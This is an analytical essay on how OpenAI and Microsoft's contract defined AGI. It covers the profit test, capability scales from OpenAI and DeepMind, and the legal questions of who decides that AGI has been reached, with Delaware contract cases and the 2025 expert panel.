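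OpenAI's forecasts to lenders and investors would have provided some check on what it told its partner. If it told its partner to expect $100 billion in profit and lenders to expect losses, it would have trouble explaining the difference, though it could say the losses came from building the next system. It also had reason to sound optimistic when raising money, so its investor presentations are hardly independent evidence.

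### A narrow product that earns $100 billion

Suppose OpenAI builds an agent that writes software better than any programmer but can't do other work. Companies everywhere buy it, and OpenAI makes $100 billion in profit. The agent fails the 2019 definition because programming is a small part of the economy, but it passes the profit test.

Landymore, citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI based on a coding agent that surpassed an advanced human programmer. That argument would have been weak under the 2019 definition but could have been quite good under the profit test, since software is an enormous market and OpenAI would only have had to show that the agent could make the required profit.

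Whether the narrow coding agent counts depends on whether a system must pass both tests. In The Decoder's December 2024 version it must, so the agent would fail. In the June 2025 version, passing the profit test alone could end Microsoft's exclusive rights, so the agent would pass.

Unless the contract limits which profits count, a product could also pass the profit test by being popular, without any advance in AI. OpenAI might reach $100 billion by putting advertisements in ChatGPT or raising its prices. Apple has made roughly that much profit in a single year, mostly from phones.

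### A general system that earns very little

Suppose OpenAI has a system that can do nearly all office work, and three competitors release equally good ones in the same month. Customers would be willing to pay $1 trillion a year for the work. Running the system costs OpenAI $200 billion a year. Because customers can switch to a competitor at any time, OpenAI can charge only $205 billion, which leaves a profit of $5 billion a year.

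At $5 billion a year, the system needs 20 years to make $100 billion. If future profits are discounted at 10 percent a year, the total never reaches $100 billion, because $5 billion a year forever is worth only $50 billion today. Most people would call this system AGI, and it would transform the economy, but nearly all the benefit would go to customers. OpenAI could argue that the system is able to make $100 billion but competitors prevent it from doing so. Microsoft could reply that a system isn't able to make $100 billion if competition keeps its prices too low.

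The $100 billion threshold was also tiny compared with some estimates of AGI's value. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, used standard economic models to estimate that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion globally, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Thezvi quotes. Even the lower figure is 12,500 times the threshold. If Korinek is anywhere near right and OpenAI keeps even a small part of the value, a system well short of AGI could pass the profit test years before AGI is built. If competition removes the profits, AGI itself could fail the test. Which error is more likely depends mainly on how many companies can build such systems.

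Nadella has proposed an economic test that avoids this problem. According to The Decoder, he argued that the real sign of AGI would be global GDP growing by 10 percent a year. The general system in this example might well produce such growth, whoever kept the profits, while a coding agent probably wouldn't. But nobody could tell how much of the growth came from OpenAI's system rather than its competitors', so a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft would need something else as well. The 10 percent threshold is also very high, which suited Microsoft.

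### Why use profit at all?

The obvious criticism is that profit doesn't measure intelligence. Thurrott's article calls AGI "fundamentally a technical term", something people can prove or disprove by using a system, and argues that the companies should have tied their deal openly to profits "instead of pretending to tie their partnership to AGI". The two cases above support this criticism. The money a system makes depends on its price, its competitors and its owner's marketing as well as on what it can do.

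This complaint is right about the label but weaker against the contract, because the profit test makes sense apart from its name. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its exclusive rights helped it recover the money. It could give up those rights more safely once OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay the capped returns. Banks do something similar when they release a parent company from its guarantee of a subsidiary's loan after the subsidiary can clearly repay it. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has explained the clause this way, but this reading would account for the otherwise strange choice of number.

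The protection was incomplete because Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights based on a forecast, possibly before it had received any profit. A test based on money already paid would have been safer for Microsoft and much simpler to check. OpenAI presumably wouldn't accept such a test because it would have had to wait until the 2030s to meet it.

The other defence is that lawyers can argue about money more easily than about intelligence. According to The Information, Microsoft executives had few reservations about the AGI provision in 2019, but Landymore reports that the Journal's sources said some had considered it "arbitrary and unenforceable". By 2023, ChatGPT had made AGI look less remote. A dollar test at least let both sides hire accountants, who could write down their assumptions and find exactly where they disagreed, a method courts routinely use to value companies.

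American judges have traditionally been wary of awarding lost profits to a new business, because nobody can show what it would have earned. A profit forecast for a new AI system would pose the same difficulty. OpenAI could defend the forecast much more easily after a few years of sales, but by then it would have lost most of the benefit of declaring sufficient AGI early.

The profit test would have been a poor replacement for the 2019 definition, which was meant to keep a very powerful technology out of ordinary commerce. A system that OpenAI judged too dangerous to sell would make no money, so it might fail the profit test because it was so powerful. The 2019 definition could still cover it if the companies had kept both.

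## OpenAI's unpublished five-level scale

Under both the 2019 definition and the profit test, a system was either AGI or not. OpenAI executives also used a five-level scale internally, but they didn't label any of the levels AGI. OpenAI staff later drafted a research paper with its own five levels, but the company never published the paper.

### The scale OpenAI showed its staff

OpenAI presented the scale to employees at a company meeting on July 9, 2024, and a spokesperson described it to the press that week. The table combines the descriptions in Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* with the shorter ones in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*.

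| Level | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions for a user over several days |
| 4 | Innovators | Help with invention, or come up with innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an organisation |

Executives told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. Senior leaders had drawn up the levels and regarded them as a work in progress. According to Bloomberg, they planned to show the scale to investors and others outside the company, and might adjust it after hearing from employees, investors and the board.

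It was unclear where AGI belonged on this scale. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at Level 5, at Level 4 or at some later Level 6. The Decoder matched the Charter's definition to Level 5, but a system could meet one standard without meeting the other. A system that runs a translation agency from end to end does the work of an organisation, but it doesn't meet the Charter's definition because translation is a tiny part of the economy. A system that beats individual professionals at most jobs would meet that definition, but might fall short of Level 5 if it can't coordinate hundreds of copies of itself.

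The levels are also not clearly in order of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra's results in research-level mathematics look closer to Level 4 than to Level 3, yet the model did much worse on the practical work that agents do. Level 4 has two versions. One requires AI to help with invention, which plenty of ordinary software does, and the other requires it to come up with inventions by itself, which very little software does.

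Axios suspected that OpenAI was only replacing one vague term with another, since "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI. That criticism seems fair for the July scale, because its one-line descriptions would have given a court little basis for a ruling.

### The draft paper

The draft paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", was more specific. WIRED, which reported on it in June 2025, had seen a version from September 2024. An AI at Level 1 could use language fluently and do a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. At Level 2 it could do longer tasks on request, including some that might take a trained expert an hour. The draft placed many of OpenAI's models at Level 1 and described some as starting to approach Level 2.

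The paper deliberately gives no single definition of AGI. It describes the term as too vague and too binary, and instead uses a spectrum of increasingly general and capable systems. OpenAI staff were drafting this argument against treating AGI as a yes-or-no threshold while the company was party to a contract that depended on whether it had reached AGI.

Several sources told WIRED that OpenAI's negotiations with Microsoft were one reason the paper never came out. OpenAI denied holding it back to protect the partnership, and another source said the paper fell short of the company's technical standards. The negotiations and the paper's quality could both have been reasons. The sources were unnamed and OpenAI had an interest in its denial, so it's unclear how much the negotiations mattered.

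Secondary coverage adds little. TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause*, a loosely worded trade blog post, described the paper as central to the negotiations and Microsoft as uneasy about it, but a published scale could well have helped Microsoft.

### Why a company might keep its scale private

If OpenAI had published the draft in late 2024 and its board had declared AGI six months later, the paper could have been used against it in court. Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration, and Windows Central noted that Microsoft could have sued, alleging bad faith. Its lawyers could have pointed out that OpenAI's own staff had placed its models at the bottom of a five-level scale. OpenAI would then have had to prove that its models had risen several levels in six months, explain why models so low on the scale counted as AGI, or disown the paper.

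Without the paper, OpenAI could have chosen a lenient reading of "most" or "outperforms" and supported it with whichever benchmarks suited its newest model. Similarly, an employer has discretion over bonuses until it publishes a standard, which employees can then hold it to.

The draft's Level 2 would have been especially useful to Microsoft because it specified a quantity. Microsoft, or anyone else with access to a model, could have given it tasks that take experts an hour and counted how many it completed. Nobody could say what would count as failing "human-level problem solving".

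This gave OpenAI a reason to keep the paper private, but not an overwhelming one. Its spokesperson had confirmed in July 2024 that the company considered itself to be at Level 1, so Microsoft already had some of this evidence. Private documents can also end up in court, as years of internal email did in Musk's lawsuit. But a draft would carry less weight than a published paper, because OpenAI could say it had never adopted the draft's criteria.

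A published scale could also have helped OpenAI later. If its models had reached the upper levels, OpenAI could have made a declaration of AGI more credible by pointing to criteria it wrote before it knew the results. OpenAI had the most reason not to publish while its models were near the bottom of the scale and it still wanted to be able to declare AGI soon. Goldman suspected something like this as early as July 2024, when she wrote that nobody could tell from the scale how close OpenAI was to AGI and that this "may be exactly the point".

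### Google DeepMind's published levels

Google DeepMind published its own scale in November 2023. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, in *Position*) rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A chess program can play far better than any human and still be narrow. For general systems, the levels refer to performance on most non-physical tasks.

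| Level | Standard for a general system | Examples in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | None yet |
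| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | None yet |

From Level 2 upwards, the scale compares a system with people who have the relevant skill. For example, it compares a system's English writing with that of fluent, literate adults.

Morris and colleagues thought that Level 2 best matched most existing definitions of AGI. They placed OpenAI's definition at Level 4, which requires a system to match the top 1 percent of skilled people at most tasks. If "humans" in that definition means typical practitioners, roughly Level 2 would be enough.

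They also addressed whether physical work counts, which makes a large difference under the 2019 definition. They left it out of their own requirements and suspected that OpenAI meant to leave it out too, because OpenAI had closed its robotics research division in 2021. This is weak evidence about the contract, since OpenAI signed it two years before the closure.

DeepMind rated autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works alone. Under this approach, a laboratory could build an AGI and choose to use it only as a tool. The 2019 contract included autonomy in its definition of AGI, so OpenAI and Microsoft could have argued over whether such a system was AGI.

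DeepMind risked little by publishing these levels, because Google owns it and it had no outside partner in Microsoft's position that could use the scale against it. Morris and colleagues also declined to state the most contentious number, the share of tasks a system must pass to count as general at a given level. They expected it to be very high but below 100 percent, since people also fail at some tasks, and left the exact figure to future research. They did not propose a set of tasks either. They wanted a benchmark to which testers could keep adding new ones, which makes sense for research but would be risky in a contract, because each side would want to choose the additions.

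*Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts a criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that DeepMind graded performance by degree but classed generality only as "narrow" or "general". They proposed five levels of generality instead. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), an agent at the fourth level can work across the majority of human cognitive domains. This is more precise about breadth, but applying it would still require a list of those domains.

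### DeepMind's later work on measurement

DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides human cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

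For each faculty, testers would give an AI system and a large sample of people the same tasks, instructions and tools, then calculate the percentage of people the system beat. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party should audit the tasks and results. No published version of OpenAI and Microsoft's clause included either safeguard.

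The result is a profile with ten scores. One system might beat 95 percent of people at reasoning but only 20 percent at learning, while another is slightly above the median at everything. Burnell and colleagues regard a score below the human median in any faculty as a significant weakness, but they don't say what profile would make a system AGI. They think even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would need further scrutiny, because no sample of people captures everything humans can do.

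They would also change the human sample, comparing AI with a representative group of adults who have finished secondary school instead of the skilled adults used in the same laboratory's 2023 levels. A system could easily draft contracts better than most people with a secondary education but worse than most lawyers, so it would do well by the newer standard and badly by the older one.

This framework would not have settled what counted as AGI under OpenAI's contract. Burnell and colleagues warn that cognitive tests cannot replace testing a system on the work it will do, and researchers still have to establish how the ten faculties relate to practical performance. Many of the tests also didn't exist yet. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition,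 attention, executive functions and social cognition.

It is also hard to decide what to test. A model's score depends partly on its harness, the surrounding software that gives it tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system because that is what people use, but they compare this to concluding that someone has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If the system has web access, a test of its memory for historical events measures its ability to search instead. A contract that relied on the profile would have to specify the harness as well as the model.

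### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Like OpenAI's draft, *AGI is not a milestone*, published by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology in 2025, argues for degrees rather than a single threshold. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion showed everyone that the Manhattan Project had succeeded and whose effects on the war and world politics followed quickly. They expect AGI to have neither an obvious moment of success nor such quick effects. New technology changes the economy only as businesses adopt it, which took decades with electricity and computing, and they see no level of ability at which adoption would suddenly speed up.

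They then consider how anyone could define AGI, and find a problem with each approach:

- A definition based on effects, such as the Charter's, describes the economy as much as the system. People won't let an AI run large experiments on patients, so it can't do a medical researcher's whole job, however able it is.
- A definition based on how a system thinks requires evidence about its internal workings that is very hard to get.
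- A definition based on test scores encourages developers to build systems that do well on the tests without being much use elsewhere.

Their reading of the Charter conflicts with DeepMind's approach. Morris and colleagues argue that a system should count as AGI once it demonstrates the ability, even if nobody uses the system, because laws and safety concerns can keep a capable system off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in effect, that a laboratory can't recreate real working conditions well enough to demonstrate the ability. If they are right, nobody could confirm that a system was AGI in the Charter's sense until years after its release. That would have suited Microsoft, whose licence would have continued in the meantime.

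They also maintain that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for how businesses should plan. Microsoft was an obvious exception while its licence depended on such a declaration. This exception doesn't undermine their view of the technology, because it came from a contract clause that Microsoft and OpenAI could have tied to any other event.

Their argument is weaker as an objection to AGI clauses in general, because the law often sets thresholds for things that change gradually. People don't mature suddenly at eighteen, and a driver just over the alcohol limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, yet both rules work because people can measure age and blood alcohol and know the limit in advance. An AGI clause could work the same way without any sudden change in the technology, provided that the parties agreed on a measure and a number.

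### Turning a scale into a yes or no

Choosing the number is difficult. Suppose testers give a new system 100 tasks and compare it with skilled adults, as DeepMind proposed in 2023. The system reaches the 50th percentile on 92 tasks, the 90th on 70 and the 99th on 45. Both companies could accept these results and still disagree about whether the system is AGI.

| Cut-off | Tasks needed | Tasks passed | AGI? |
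|---|---|---|---|
| Competent on most tasks | 51 | 92 | Yes |
| Competent on 95% of tasks | 95 | 92 | No |
| Expert on most tasks | 51 | 70 | Yes |
| Expert on 90% of tasks | 90 | 70 | No |
| Exceptional on most tasks | 51 | 45 | No |

To get one answer, someone has to choose the tasks, the people to compare the system with, the level of performance it must reach, and the share of tasks on which it must reach that level. If the comparison group were adults with a high-school education, the same system might reach the 50th percentile on 98 tasks and meet the 95 percent cut-off that it misses in the table.

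Even then, a system's score may be too close to the cut-off to tell whether it passed. Burnell and colleagues point out that an AI system can give very different results when it repeats the same task. If it passes 49 tasks on Monday and 53 on Tuesday, evaluators need a rule for how many attempts to average before they can say whether it meets a cut-off of 51.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical conditions for its "Baby AGI" level. Among other things, a system must sustain a project for at least 30 days and improve at a minimum rate for the resources it uses. Auditors must publish that rate before the audit period begins, which stops either side from changing it after seeing the results. But the scale offers no obvious reason to prefer 30 days to 20 or 60, and it allows people in each field to tighten the thresholds over time, so a company about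 to lose a licence would dispute every figure.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He judged it by several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Three other kinds did not, including those based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and economic definitions gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He did all the scoring himself, so another researcher might get different results, but the example shows how the choice of definition can decide the matter before anyone tests a system. He concluded that nobody can rule on a contractual right that depends on AGI until someone has defined the term.

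No other AI laboratory is publicly reported to have a private AGI threshold. DeepMind published its levels without setting a threshold for AGI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links each AI Safety Level to particular containment and deployment measures, but those levels track dangerous capabilities, not progress towards AGI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI". OpenAI had both a scale and a contract that depended on AGI, but it is not known to have specified which level would count as AGI under the contract, which left that decision to its board.

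## Who decides that AGI has been reached

The 2019 definition was so loose that a lot depended on who applied it. At first, OpenAI's board alone decided whether AGI had been reached. For the profit test, the board reportedly also needed Microsoft's agreement. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to confirm any declaration of AGI.

To compare these procedures, suppose the coding agent that OpenAI executives reportedly discussed beats 95 out of 100 professional programmers on jobs that take them a week, but does no other work especially well. Software developers earn roughly 2 percent of American wages. Suppose also that OpenAI's board votes to declare the agent AGI, and Microsoft disagrees.

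OpenAI's companies are organised in Delaware, whose courts hear many of the largest American business disputes. Delaware law is therefore a reasonable guide to what would happen next, even if the contract names another state.

### OpenAI's board alone

*Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes contract wording that covers what AGI is, but not who decides whether it has been reached. The evidence for the board's role comes from OpenAI's old governance page, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, and from a report by The Information, summarised by The Decoder.

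In November 2023, Microsoft's licence depended on the judgement of a six-member board. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide 'when we've attained AGI'* listed the members as Altman, Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. None of them represented Microsoft. Within days, four of the six had fired Altman without consulting Microsoft, and by the end of the month D'Angelo was the only one left on the board.

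Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was "unusual" to give a board such a specific technical decision, but that he saw no legal obstacle. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises start-ups, said the directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission. Casey still expected trouble, because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the nonprofit's mission. He said Microsoft might have agreed that OpenAI owed it no duties, but "that just doesn't sound like the way Microsoft would negotiate".

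Under the business judgment rule, American courts usually defer to directors' honest, informed business decisions. The rule protects directors from claims that they ran their company badly, but it doesn't make one party's interpretation of a contract final, so Microsoft could still have sued for breach.

The outcome of the lawsuit would have depended on what exactly ended the licence. In contract law, a condition is an uncertain event on which a duty depends. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow, defines it as an event that must occur before performance becomes due. An insurer, for example, owes nothing until the house burns down. A contract can also make an event end a duty, as AGI would have ended OpenAI's duty to license its newest technology to Microsoft.

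If the event was AGI itself, the board's vote was only OpenAI's opinion. A court would decide whether the agent met the definition, and OpenAI would probably have to prove that it did, because OpenAI was claiming that its duty had ended. If the event was the board's determination, the court would decide only whether the board had made that determination properly, even if the judge would have decided differently.

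"Properly" has two meanings here, as two court cases show. In New York in 1886, a customer had promised to pay for altered boilers once he was satisfied with them, then refused although they worked. The court made him pay because a reasonable owner would have been satisfied. In Michigan in 1878, a father refused a portrait of his dead daughter that he had agreed to buy if he liked it. The court let him, even though the portrait might have been excellent. Judges prefer the reasonable-owner standard when outsiders can assess the thing in question, and let the buyer decide in matters of taste.

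Whether a system is AGI is more a technical question than a matter of taste. Experts disagree about it, but they can test a system and give reasons, so a court would probably ask whether a reasonable board could have reached the same conclusion as OpenAI's. The contract could change that by leaving the decision to the board's "sole discretion". Microsoft would then have to show that the board acted in bad faith, which would breach the duty of good faith and fair dealing implied in every American contract.

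Bad faith is hard to prove, even against a company with an obvious motive. In 2015 the pipeline company Energy Transfer agreed to buy a rival, Williams, on condition that Energy Transfer's own tax lawyers, Latham & Watkins, gave an opinion that part of the deal should be tax-free. Energy prices then fell, Energy Transfer came to regret the deal, and Latham concluded that it couldn't give the opinion. Other tax specialists disagreed with Latham. A Delaware judge accepted that Energy Transfer wanted to get out of the deal, but he asked only whether Latham had reached its view honestly. He found that it had, and he let Energy Transfer end the deal. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the result in 2017.

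OpenAI could have cited that case to argue that wanting to end Microsoft's licence didn't invalidate the board's decision. Microsoft could have replied that Latham was an outside firm with a reputation to protect, while OpenAI's directors were assessing their own company's product.

For the coding agent, Microsoft's best argument is that the board misread the contract. Two percent of wages is far less than "most economically valuable work", and judges decide for themselves what a contract means, even if one side sincerely reads it differently. OpenAI's best reply is that the agent can do far more than programming because it can write programs for bookkeeping, logistics and much else. To accept this, a court would have to find that such programs existed and outperformed people at most paid work, and that the agent and its programs together were one "system". On the facts supposed here, OpenAI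 would almost certainly lose.

OpenAI would have a better chance if the contract gave the board sole discretion. Microsoft would search the directors' emails for signs that they didn't believe their own declaration, or had timed it to extract better terms. OpenAI could offer evidence of sincerity. OODA Loop's 2025 news brief *OpenAI-Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get* reports that Altman and other executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach it. Even with sole discretion, a judge might doubt that directors who had read the definition thought a programming tool met it.

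Which company had to go to court would depend on whether Microsoft already had the agent. OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's servers, so if Microsoft was already selling the agent, it could continue, and OpenAI would have to ask a judge to stop it. If OpenAI had not yet handed the agent over, Microsoft would have to sue and ask for temporary access during the case. Microsoft's customers couldn't sue in its place, because they weren't parties to the contract. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could ask whether OpenAI's directors had served its mission, but they might just as easily complain that the board had declared AGI too late.

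### The board with Microsoft's agreement

Under the 2023 profit test, OpenAI's board could reportedly recognise "sufficient AGI" only with Microsoft's agreement, which Microsoft could not unreasonably withhold. It is unclear whether Microsoft had to approve the board's conclusion or, as The Decoder summarised it, only the method of calculation.

Landlords and tenants have disputed this kind of promise for decades. In 1985 the California Supreme Court considered a landlord at San Jose's airport who would not let a tenant transfer a lease on hangar space unless the rent went up. It ruled that a landlord needed a commercially reasonable ground for refusing, such as doubts about the new tenant's finances, and that wanting more rent was not one. A company with a right of this kind can refuse even if it is mistaken, as long as its reason concerns the matter it was asked to approve and is one that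 a sensible company in its position could have had.

The board now presents its coding agent as sufficient AGI, forecasting that profits will grow by 45 percent a year and pass the threshold within five years. Microsoft's staff expect 25 percent, which would fall short, so Microsoft refuses. This time OpenAI has to sue, and would normally have to prove that the refusal was unreasonable. The court wouldn't have to decide how much the agent will earn. Because 25 percent is a sensible forecast for a product that has just gone on sale, Microsoft would probably win, even if 45 percent was equally sensible.

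Microsoft would have a weaker case if it had offered to agree in exchange for a longer licence. This was a real risk because Microsoft had used another consent right in this way. According to The Decoder, it withheld approval of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 because it wanted to remove the AGI clause. No reasonableness requirement is publicly known to have limited that veto. If Microsoft had refused to recognise sufficient AGI for the same reason, OpenAI could have compared it to the landlord in San Jose.

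If Microsoft could approve only the method, it had much less protection. It might have agreed to a formula in 2023, and the board could have put a growth rate of 45 percent into it two years later. Microsoft could then have objected only that the board had misapplied the formula or chosen the numbers dishonestly.

If the 2019 definition was still in the contract, neither version stopped the board from declaring AGI under it without asking Microsoft. Using that definition would have been the obvious choice for a system that did most office work but made little money, and a poor choice for a narrow coding agent.

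### What happened when a regulator was the judge

Even when an independent party decides whether an event has happened, the parties to a contract can still have plenty to dispute. Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in April 2019. It paid $3.4 billion in cash, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*. J&J also promised up to $2.35 billion more if two Auris devices, iPlatform and Monarch, reached certain milestones with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

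The devices reached none of the milestones, according to Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026). Auris's former shareholders, represented by Fortis Advisors, argued that J&J had caused the failure, not that the FDA had got it wrong. J&J had promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the milestones, but kept some discretion over how to do so. The shareholders accused J&J of failing to support iPlatform and of being too slow to win approvals, according to Stempel's *Johnson & Johnson's $1 billion loss from robotics takeover reduced* (2026).

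The contract required J&J to put as much effort into the project as it put into its own priority devices. Lori Will, the Delaware trial judge, found that J&J had instead made iPlatform compete with a surgical robot it was already developing, and later combined the two programmes. She also found that J&J had committed fraud before the sale by presenting one of the Monarch milestones as close to certain, without revealing that a patient's death had led to an FDA inquiry into technology the milestone depended on. In September 2024 she awarded the shareholders more than $1 billion.

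*Regulatory Shift Was Foreseeable* (2026), a post on a blog for deal lawyers, lists J&J's several grounds for appeal. J&J argued that Will had misread the efforts clause, taken away discretion that the contract gave J&J and rewritten the deal. In January 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court agreed with J&J on only one point, about the first iPlatform milestone. The contract tied that payment to one type of FDA clearance, and the FDA then decided that such robots needed a different type. Will had ruled that the duty of good faith obliged J&J to try for the new type instead.

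The higher court disagreed. Crofton, Croke and Lin (2026), in *Tips From Del. Decision Nixing Major Earnout Damages Award*, describe the doctrine as a narrow one that lets a court supply a term when a gap in the contract threatens the parties' reasonable expectations. Here the companies could have foreseen that the FDA might change its requirements and written a rule for it. The trial award included $300 million for this milestone, according to *Strategic Earnout Drafting Implications from Delaware Supreme Court in J&J/Auris* (Java, 2026). The final judgment, on January 26, was for about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the firm that represented the shareholders.

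The Delaware Supreme Court's J&J ruling would have helped each side in an AGI dispute. J&J's discretion didn't excuse it from a promise it had made in writing, and OpenAI's board would have had the same difficulty if it ignored the written definition. But Microsoft couldn't have expected a judge to add a benchmark or an outside review to the 2019 terms, because two large companies with good lawyers could easily have foreseen an argument over whether AGI had arrived. The general lesson is in the title of Holmes, Halper and colleagues (2026), *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*.

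The Auris case also suggests that OpenAI might have had a claim if Microsoft had held back promised computing capacity. Microsoft supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, and it stood to lose its licence if that training produced AGI. A party that wrongfully prevents a condition from being met generally can't rely on that failure, so OpenAI could have argued that Microsoft was to blame if AGI came late or not at all. No public evidence suggests that Microsoft held back capacity.

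The shareholders sued in 2020 and did not get a final judgment until 2026. If a case about AGI took as long, the disputed model would be several generations out of date by the end. Delaware courts can rule much faster when a deal is about to collapse, and the judge in the Williams case ruled within two months of the complaint about the tax opinion. But he only had to assess one law firm's honesty, while a judge in an AGI case would have to assess an AI system's abilities across the economy.

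### The independent expert panel

The October 2025 agreement took the final decision away from OpenAI's board. OpenAI announced that once it declared AGI, "an independent expert panel" would verify the declaration. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* credited the panel with "ending months of uncertainty over who gets to decide". This gave the panel too much credit, since nobody outside the companies knew who would be on it.

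| Part of the procedure | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|
| Who starts it | OpenAI, by declaring AGI |
| Who confirms it | An "independent expert panel" |
| Definition the panel applies | Nothing |
| Number of members, and their names | Nothing |
| Who appoints and pays them | Nothing |
| Standard of proof, and whether a majority is enough | Nothing |
| Access to models and internal tests | Nothing |
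| Microsoft's right to be heard | Nothing |
| Deadline | Nothing |
| Appeal | Nothing |

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticized the companies for turning AGI into a label they could apply or withdraw whenever it suited them. The criticism was fair about the secrecy, but it overlooked how much the companies' interests differed. OpenAI stood to gain from an early finding of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, so neither could use the label freely unless the other agreed or the panel was biased.

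How the members were appointed therefore mattered most. In commercial disputes, each side often picks one member and those two pick a third, who has the deciding vote if they disagree. Finding that third person would have been awkward, because the people who know most about frontier models tend to work, or to have recently worked, for OpenAI, Microsoft or a competitor. The choice of members also depends on the definition, since computer scientists and labour economists could apply the 2019 wording, but a profit test would need accountants.

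The standard of proof could decide a close case. Most civil claims need only be shown to be more likely true than not, but some require "clear and convincing" evidence. An expert who was 60 percent sure that a system was AGI would confirm the declaration under the usual standard and reject it under the stricter one.

Without a deadline, Microsoft would have benefited from a slow decision, because OpenAI's revenue payments continued until the panel verified AGI. At 20 percent of the $20 billion in annualised revenue that Warren cited for 2025, those payments came to about $330 million a month.

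OpenAI also left open which of its boards would make the declaration. Since the restructuring, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company beneath it, OpenAI Group, have each had a board. OpenAI lists eleven Foundation directors, of whom only Altman and D'Angelo were on the 2023 board. Ten of the eleven also joined the Group's board as full members. As Foundation directors they answer to the mission, but as Group directors they must also consider shareholders, including Microsoft, which held about 27 percent. The Foundation can replace the Group's directors at any time, so it could probably have prevailed in a disagreement.

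The announcement describes the arrival of AGI in three different ways. Some of Microsoft's rights lasted until the panel "verifies AGI", others lasted "until Artificial General Intelligence", and a limit on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology applied "prior to AGI being declared". The signed contract may treat all three as the same moment. Under a literal reading, though, a declaration by OpenAI would have lifted the limit even if the panel then rejected the declaration, which would have given OpenAI a reason not to declare AGI casually.

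OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in February 2026 that the process was unchanged, but they did not fill any of these gaps. Altman showed little interest in settling on criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that OpenAI planned to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and to "define what that means" at that point, instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. A panel can't postpone the definition as a research laboratory can, because it needs criteria to judge whether AGI has been reached.

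### Experts or arbitrators?

Whether the losing side could challenge the panel would depend on what kind of body the contract made it.

Arbitrators work like private judges. They hear evidence and argument, decide questions of law as well as fact, and issue an award that courts will enforce. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set an award aside only for serious faults such as corruption, evident bias or a decision on something outside the arbitrators' powers, not for an ordinary mistake about the law or the facts.

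In an expert determination, a specialist answers a narrow question of fact, such as the value of a company's stock of goods. The answer usually binds the parties, but the expert has no general power to interpret the contract. Delaware's Supreme Court endorsed this distinction in 2023. In an earlier case, Westinghouse bought a nuclear construction business from Chicago Bridge & Iron in 2015, then claimed that the seller owed it more than $2 billion under a price-adjustment clause. The contract sent disagreements about the adjustment to an independent auditor acting "as an expert and not as an arbitrator". In 2017 Delaware's Supreme Court held that the auditor could settle only a limited set of accounting differences, and it blocked Westinghouse's much larger claims.

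The terms "expert panel" and "verified" suggest an expert determination, though that depends on the contract's wording. In an expert determination, the panel could find, for example, that a system outperforms people at work that earns 52 percent of wages but makes up 30 percent of jobs. It couldn't make a final ruling on whether "most" refers to wages or jobs, because that is a question about what the contract means. The companies would still have to go to court over the hardest part of the definition, unless they had settled it in the unpublished text.

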